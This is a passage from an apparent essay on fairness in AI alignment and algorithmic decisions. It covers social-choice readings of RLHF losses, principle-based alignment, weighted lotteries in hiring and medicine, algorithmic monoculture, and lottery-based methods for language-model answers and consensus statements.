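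The Copeland loss levels off as the gap between two answers' scores grows, so widening an already large gap barely lowers the loss. A small penalty stops the scores from growing without limit. An and colleagues prove that the losses match the voting rules as certain smoothing settings approach their limits, and they confirm the predicted behaviour in synthetic experiments.

Under these rules, fairness means that each comparison gets one vote and the majority wins. This is an improvement if the main worry is that irrelevant answers or unusual data will overturn a clear majority. It doesn't help the 40% who care more about Y, because the strength of their preference isn't counted. An and colleagues' more general point is hard to dispute. A loss function already includes a way of resolving disagreement, so developers might as well choose it openly.

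In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) consider many questions together and measure each person's welfare as their expected gain over a model that picks answers at random. If each person's utility is a weighted sum of an answer's features, the best policy solves a linear optimisation problem. The developer can then add limits, such as a maximum loss for any person or group. Protecting the worst-off person as far as possible is a special case.

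Considering several questions together can allow a compromise without a lottery. Suppose that on a second question the larger group prefers its answer by 4 units and the smaller group prefers the alternative by 2.

| Policy | Larger group's total gain | Smaller group's total gain |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the majority on both questions | +3 | −3 |
| Follow whichever group cares more | +1 | +1 |
| Choose at random on both questions | 0 | 0 |

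A rule that no group may do worse than it would with random answers would exclude the first policy but allow the second. The second policy also has the higher average gain, 1 compared with 0.6.

Finding out who cares more is difficult because people can gain by exaggerating their preferences if stronger ones have more influence. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a separate vote on each question gives nobody a reason to lie, because it records only which answer each person prefers. But deciding these votes by majority leads to the first policy, which is the worst of the three for the smaller group. They also study rules that let a randomly chosen person decide, which give nobody a reason to lie either. Majority voting needs only pooled comparisons, but limiting how much any person or group may lose requires separate information about their preferences, which standard RLHF does not keep.

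### Whether preferences are the right starting point

A more basic objection is that fair treatment does not begin with preferences. In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel and Keeling (2025) argue that two common goals for AI systems (following human intentions, and being helpful, honest and harmless) give too little guidance when several parties are involved. They also argue that both goals have the wrong kind of justification, because neither accounts for the need to justify a system's behaviour to the people it affects, who may disagree about what is valuable. They would instead align AI systems with principles that result from a fair process.

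*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) argues that the task is to find fair principles that people can endorse despite their moral disagreements, rather than to discover the true ones. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) develops this view and applies it to the competing claims of users, developers and society. It suggests that principles from a fair process of public deliberation could settle these claims, and mentions efforts to collect views from representative samples or from the communities that AI affects most.

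The Pell Grant example shows why this is attractive. A method that aggregates preferences weighs many people's slight annoyance against a few people's urgent need, so its result depends on how many of each use the product. A principle could instead require a college adviser to tell students about financial aid they may qualify for. High-income students could hardly call this unfair to them. A principle can also protect people who never took part in the comparisons, whose preferences RLHF cannot count.

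But even with principles, someone has to weigh people's interests. A chatbot that mentions every possible grant in every answer would be useless, so someone has to decide how much to inconvenience most users for the sake of the rest. Principles can also conflict. Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic, uses a written list of principles to guide comparisons between answers. Hollender and Kraiczy treat each principle as a voter and show that the same failure can occur. An answer can be less helpful and more toxic than another and still get the higher reward.

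A fair process for choosing principles faces a similar problem. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims* uses Broome's theory to argue that the process should respect people's claims in proportion to their strength. This requires judging how strong each claim is, which is close to comparing utilities, something the approach might have seemed to avoid. Gabriel has also argued, in an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, that some uses of AI must be publicly justified and produce fair outcomes, with particular attention to the worst-off. If so, a fair process is not enough on its own.

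Gabriel and Franklin suggest in *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?* that impartial deliberation could identify suitable principles. But when Harsanyi and Rawls each asked what an impartial person would choose, Harsanyi arrived at maximizing average utility and Rawls at priority for the worst-off. Schuster and Kilov (2025) argue in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* that crowdsourcing, RLHF and constitutional AI all fail to make morally controversial answers politically legitimate when reasonable people disagree.

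Gabriel and Keeling can accept that every principle involves trade-offs and still deny that a company's engineers should settle them by picking a loss function. This seems the most persuasive part of their case. It addresses who should choose the rule and how they should justify it, but not which rule they should choose. A public assembly that considered the 60/40 example would still have to decide whether the people who prefer Y should get it always, never or a third of the time.

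## When random decisions and answers give people a fair chance

If people who prefer answer Y should get it a third of the time, a language model has to choose its answers at random. Most chatbots already do, and an employer or hospital could easily add a random step to its software. But randomness gives people a fair chance only if the probabilities reflect the strength of their claims. Whether they do is easiest to judge for jobs, loans and medical treatment, where it is clear what is scarce and who wants it.

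### The case for weighted lotteries

Employers that use screening software usually rank applicants by predicted performance and interview those at the top. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, argue that employers should often hold a lottery instead. They start from Broome's view that a slightly stronger claim should not simply override a weaker one. Their lottery fills one place at a time, and each remaining applicant's chance of getting the next place is proportional to the strength of their claim. If three applicants have claims of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, their chances of getting the first place are 45%, 30% and 25%.

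Their second argument is that predictions of people's claims are uncertain. The data may include few similar people or leave out something important, and equally accurate models can make different predictions about the same person. If an employer always picks the top scores, anyone whose score is wrongly below the cutoff is certain to be rejected.

Uncertainty alone does not justify a lottery. If a hospital's best estimates give one patient a 51% chance of survival and another 49%, treating the first maximises the expected number of survivors, even if the estimates are rough. The argument for a lottery also needs the premise that people have a claim to a chance, or that the same errors will affect them repeatedly.

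How much a weighted lottery lowers the expected survival rate of whoever gets treated depends on the gap between the claims. For these two patients, the rate falls from 51% to about 50%. If their chances are 75% and 25%, it falls from 75% to 62.5%. *Fair by chance on the use of algorithms in therapeutic decisions* (2026) accepts such losses and argues that each patient's chance of a therapy should match her probability score. Jain, Creel and Wilson are more cautious. In response to Hooker's objection that a very weak claim might beat a very strong one, they suggest a partial lottery, in which the strongest claims win outright and only people near the cut-off enter the draw.

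They tested this on Swiss data about unemployed people, assuming a support programme with places for a quarter of them. The programme aimed to reach those who would otherwise be out of work for at least a year. Choosing the people with the highest predicted risk of this was right 63.3% of the time. Filling half of the places that way and the rest by a lottery among people near the cut-off reduced this accuracy by only 0.8%.

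Another version used disagreement between models to decide who entered the lottery. The researchers trained 11 models on different samples of the data, gave places outright to people whom every model ranked in the top quarter, and held a lottery among people whom only some models ranked there. With one type of model, the method allocated 32% of the places by chance and was right 64.1% of the time, compared with 64.3% without a lottery.

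### When many institutions use the same model

In *Fairness and randomness in decision-making*, Vredenburgh (2025) defends using lotteries for more than breaking ties, particularly when selection criteria are arbitrary and highly standardised. An applicant who fails one employer's arbitrary criterion may lose only that job, but could lose every option if all employers' software applies the same criterion.

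Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that used screening software from one company, pymetrics. Applicants played online games, and a model for each position used the results to recommend or reject them. The company reused the results for up to 330 days, so one poor performance could count against someone many times. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% were rejected by the models for all ten. The models rejected 41.8% of applications on average, and if ten decisions at that rate were independent, only about one applicant in 6,000 would be rejected every time. After allowing for differences between positions, Bommasani and colleagues still found that more people were rejected for every position they applied to than chance would produce.

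This does not show that the software was unfair. Someone unsuited to all ten jobs would also fail ten separate, perfectly accurate tests. The researchers had no measure of applicants' ability. They point out that rejections looked independent in an earlier study of large US employers, but that study used invented résumés designed to be equally appealing, which removed a major reason for employers to agree.

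Their simulation is more informative. They ran 939 applicants through 495 of the company's models, and each applicant passed at least 52. But applicants would have to try 25 plausible positions to bring the risk of being rejected from all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026) reply in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that a shared model does not leave more people without work. If there are 90 jobs and 100 candidates, ten people miss out whether or not employers use the same ranking, because once the first employer has hired the top candidate, the next hires the runner-up. This is a good answer to the fear that shared models cause unemployment, but it is less convincing for loans, because lenders who judge applicants separately may approve more people in total. It also doesn't settle who should miss out. Creel argues that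 people excluded everywhere by a shared system could reasonably reject it if a cheap alternative would reduce such exclusion, and she favours having each firm randomise.

Giving each employer a different model may not help the people at risk. In an example from Hedden and Raghavan, one employer ranks three candidates A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A. They hire A and C. If both rankings reverse the next year, they hire A and C again, so B gets no job in either year despite always ranking second. A lottery would give B a chance each year.

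Choosing a model at random does not guarantee every qualified person a chance either. Creel and Deborah Hellman suggested that institutions each pick at random from a set of equally accurate models. Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the idea in *Allocation Multiplicity* by simulating a health programme with too few places. Between 10% and 30% of qualified patients got no place under any of the models, depending on how the researchers generated them. Equally accurate models tend to favour the same people, so helping the rest requires some randomness in choosing between people.

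More randomness is not always fairer. Hedden and Raghavan point out that if two candidates' fair chances are 90% and 10%, always hiring the first is closer to the ideal than tossing a coin.

### Accuracy, accountability and reasons

The most obvious objection to lotteries is that they select worse candidates. Jain, Creel and Wilson reply that this loss may not be real, because nobody knows the true strength of people's claims. Their own results only partly support this, since all of their lotteries performed slightly worse on the Swiss data than choosing the top predictions. But the losses were often small. In one simulation with at least three institutions, giving up 2% of expected performance reduced the share of people whom every institution rejected by more than 20%. That seems worthwhile for job interviews, but it is harder to accept for a treatment where worse performance means more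 deaths.

Accountability is another concern. Hedden and Raghavan argue that discrimination is easier to detect when every outcome follows from a single ranking. The pymetrics study supports them, because one company's records let researchers follow applicants across employers. In 10.6% of positions, the software selected Black applicants at a significantly lower rate than the most successful group, with a ratio below the four-fifths that US regulators use as a warning sign. This disparity did not show in the overall averages. A lottery weighted by the same scores would still give Black applicants lower odds in those positions.

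Staff could also cheat in a lottery by repeating the draw until a friend won. Institutions can prevent this by publishing the weights, fixing the list of entrants in advance and keeping a record of the draw. An auditor could then check the odds much as they would check a ranking.

Rejected applicants may also want a reason. *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (2024) reports that survey participants strongly disliked random decisions, perhaps because they expected machine learning to find the best allocation. An employer can explain why it held a lottery and how it set the odds, but not why one applicant lost and an equally good one won. When two applicants are nearly equal, explaining the lottery is at least more honest than citing a score difference that the employer cannot measure reliably.

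Jain, Creel and Wilson reject lotteries in criminal justice because defendants do not compete for a limited number of acquittals, and each is entitled to a judgement on their own case.

### Why ordinary sampling is not a fair lottery

A language model gives each possible next word a probability, and the software usually picks one at random. RLHF changes these probabilities. If its penalty for departing from the original model has strength β, the best policy gives each answer y a probability proportional to

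p₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β),

where p₀(y) is its probability under the original model and r(y) is its reward.

Suppose, as before, that 60% of users prefer X by 2 units and 40% prefer Y by 4. The reward model then scores X about 0.143 higher than Y. If the original model gives the two answers equal probabilities, the trained model answers X with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−0.143/β)).

This is 0.54 at β = 1 and 0.81 at β = 0.1. Other starting points give very different results.

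| Original probability of X | After training, β = 1 | After training, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 32% |
| 50% | 54% | 81% |
| 90% | 91% | 97% |

These probabilities depend on what the original model happened to say and on β, rather than on anyone's claim. Developers set β mainly to stop the model from drifting towards strange answers that score well. If the original model were equally likely to give either answer, a developer could choose β ≈ 0.35 to give X a 60% chance, matching the share of users who prefer it. But if another question also split users 60 to 40, and both groups preferred their answer by 2 units, the same β would give the majority's answer a 70% chance. Developers can also remove the lottery entirely by running the model so that it always picks the most probable word.

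### Lotteries based on majority votes

A maximal lottery picks an answer at random, with probabilities chosen so that no other lottery beats it on average when each supplies one random answer and the two answers face a majority vote. This is useful when majority preferences form a cycle. Suppose 40% of users rank three answers A, B, C, another 35% rank them B, C, A, and 25% rank them C, A, B. Then 65% prefer A to B, 75% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A, so for any fixed answer, a majority prefers a different one.

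The maximal lottery gives A, B and C probabilities of 50%, 20% and 30%. Against this lottery, each answer has an average margin of zero. A, for example, gains 0.2 × 30 = 6 points from beating B and loses 0.3 × 20 = 6 points from losing to C.

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) explains that Nash learning from human feedback applies this rule to language models. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) describes an experiment with cyclic preferences over three colours. A model trained by a method based on maximal lotteries gave each colour about a third of the time, while one trained by RLHF always gave the same, arbitrary colour.

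This is a reasonable way to settle a cycle, but the odds do not match people's claims. In the example above, B is the first choice of 35% of users and has a 20% chance of being chosen, while C is the first choice of 25% and has a 30% chance. Minorities have even less protection when there is no cycle. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes that an answer that beats every other answer by a majority gets all the probability. In the 60/40 example, the model would therefore always answer X.

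### Lotteries that no group can improve on

Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, use a rule that does protect minorities. They want a language model to write a statement on behalf of n people who disagree. A lottery p over possible statements is in the ex ante core if there is no group S and no other lottery q such that

(|S|/n) × Uᵢ(q) ≥ Uᵢ(p) for everyone in S,

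with a strict inequality for at least one of them. Here Uᵢ is person i's expected utility and |S| is the size of the group. In effect, a group of 40% could break away and control the answer 40% of the time, but would have to count the rest of the time as worth nothing. If the group would still do better that way, the lottery is not in the core.

In the 60/40 example, suppose each group's worse answer is worth 0. The people who prefer Y could secure 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 by breaking away, so they must get Y at least 40% of the time. By the same reasoning, the others must get X at least 60% of the time. The only lottery that satisfies both conditions picks X 60% of the time and Y 40% of the time.

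| Method | Probability of X |
|---|---|
| RLHF with an even start, β = 1 | 0.54 |
| RLHF with an even start, β = 0.1 | 0.81 |
| Maximal lottery or Nash learning | 1 |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 0.67 |
| Ex ante core | 0.60 |

The core does not require a lottery when there is a good compromise. If a third answer were worth 1.5 to each person who prefers X and 3 to each person who prefers Y, everyone would rather have it for certain than face the 60/40 lottery. The lottery would then no longer be in the core, but always giving the compromise would be.

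Blair and Larson find a lottery in the core in three steps:

1. Prompt a language model with each participant's written opinion, and use the probability that it would write a given statement as that participant's utility for the statement.
2. Build a tree of possible statements from the likeliest next words, and find the lottery over complete statements that maximises the product of participants' expected utilities. A lottery that does this is always in the core.
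3. Convert the lottery into probabilities for each word. A word's probability is the share of the remaining probability that belongs to complete statements containing it at that point.

They prove that writing word by word in this way reproduces the chosen lottery. They tested it on an artificial tree with three options at each of four steps, giving 81 possible statements. No group could do better by breaking away, however strongly the simulated participants disagreed. When the researchers instead picked the statement with the highest total utility, groups could gain a great deal by breaking away as disagreement grew.

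For real opinions, the researchers tested a different method, which searches for one statement to suit the least satisfied participant. They scored each statement by how improbable it is, per word, under the model for the participant it fits worst, so lower is better. Their best search averaged 2.87, compared with 6.35 for the best of four ordinary samples. But the search optimises this same score, so the result is weak evidence of whether people would like the statements. In a separate test with 42 people, the correlation between the model's probabilities and their ratings was somewhat low, according to the researchers.

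The utilities are the weakest part of the method. If each of a statement's 20 words becomes 10% less probable under someone's model, its utility to that person falls by 88%. Few people would consider a statement almost worthless because it fit their views slightly less well. The guarantee is mathematically sound, but it protects the actual participants only to the extent that the utilities reflect their interests.

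### One draw for everyone or one for each user

A group that publishes a joint statement needs one random draw, because everyone gets the same text, while a chatbot draws separately in each conversation. Suppose 600 of a chatbot's 1,000 users prefer answer X, 400 prefer answer Y, and it gives X with a probability of 60% and Y otherwise. A single draw for everyone would satisfy either 600 people or 400. Separate draws would satisfy about 520, including some from each group. Each user's chance of being satisfied is the same under both arrangements, as is the average number of satisfied users, 520. The ex ante core depends only on expected utilities, so it cannot distinguish between the two.

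Whether employers share one random draw or hold separate ones can matter a great deal to applicants. Suppose ten employers each have one interview left to give to one of the same two equally strong applicants. If they share one draw, one applicant gets all ten interviews and the other gets none. If each employer holds its own draw, the probability that either applicant gets none is 1 in 512. Each applicant gets five interviews on average under either system, but anyone who cares about fair outcomes should prefer separate draws.

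A chatbot that can draw separately for each user may not need a draw at all. Unlike a hospital with one kidney and two patients, it can give X to one user and Y to another. If it can find out what each user wants, or include both answers, it can satisfy everyone. A lottery makes sense only when the system cannot tell users apart or when they must share one answer. Even then, the draw is hardly binding if users can ask again. With a 40% chance of Y each time, someone who tries three times has a 78% chance of seeing it at least once, so the lottery favours people with the time and knowledge to keep asking.

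### Users who ask only once

Suppose a college adviser chatbot mentions the Pell Grant to low-income students 10% of the time. A student who asks ten separate times has about a 65% chance of hearing about it, but a student who asks once has a 90% chance of missing it and may never find out that the grant exists.

A 10% chance of getting the information is better for this student than none, but it is a poor substitute for actually getting it. A patient who loses a fair draw for a kidney can at least be told that someone with an equal claim received it, but when a chatbot withholds a sentence about financial aid, other users gain at most a slightly shorter answer. If a good answer takes so little effort to provide, people who need it have a claim to the answer itself, rather than to a chance of getting it.

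### Answers that no lottery should include

A fair draw cannot make a harmful answer acceptable. Suppose 10% of users prefer false advice about a drug dose, and everyone else prefers the correct dose. If the false advice is among the permitted answers and each group places no value on the other's answer, the ex ante core requires the chatbot to give the false advice 10% of the time. But users have no claim to a false answer just because they want it, especially if others might act on it. As in a criminal trial, the right answer to a factual question does not depend on how many people want it.

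Someone therefore has to decide which answers may enter the draw, and that decision can matter more than the odds. Blair and Larson compare it to an election, in which voters choose only among the candidates who run. In their method, a language model proposes the likely next words, so a statement that needs other words has no chance, however many participants would support it. Blair and Larson also prove that there is no limit to how much everyone can lose when a shortcut for handling long texts removes the statements that all participants value most. Until researchers understand the method better, Blair and Larson recommend using the statements it produces to inform further discussion, not as binding decisions. In that discussion, participants could suggest something the model left out.
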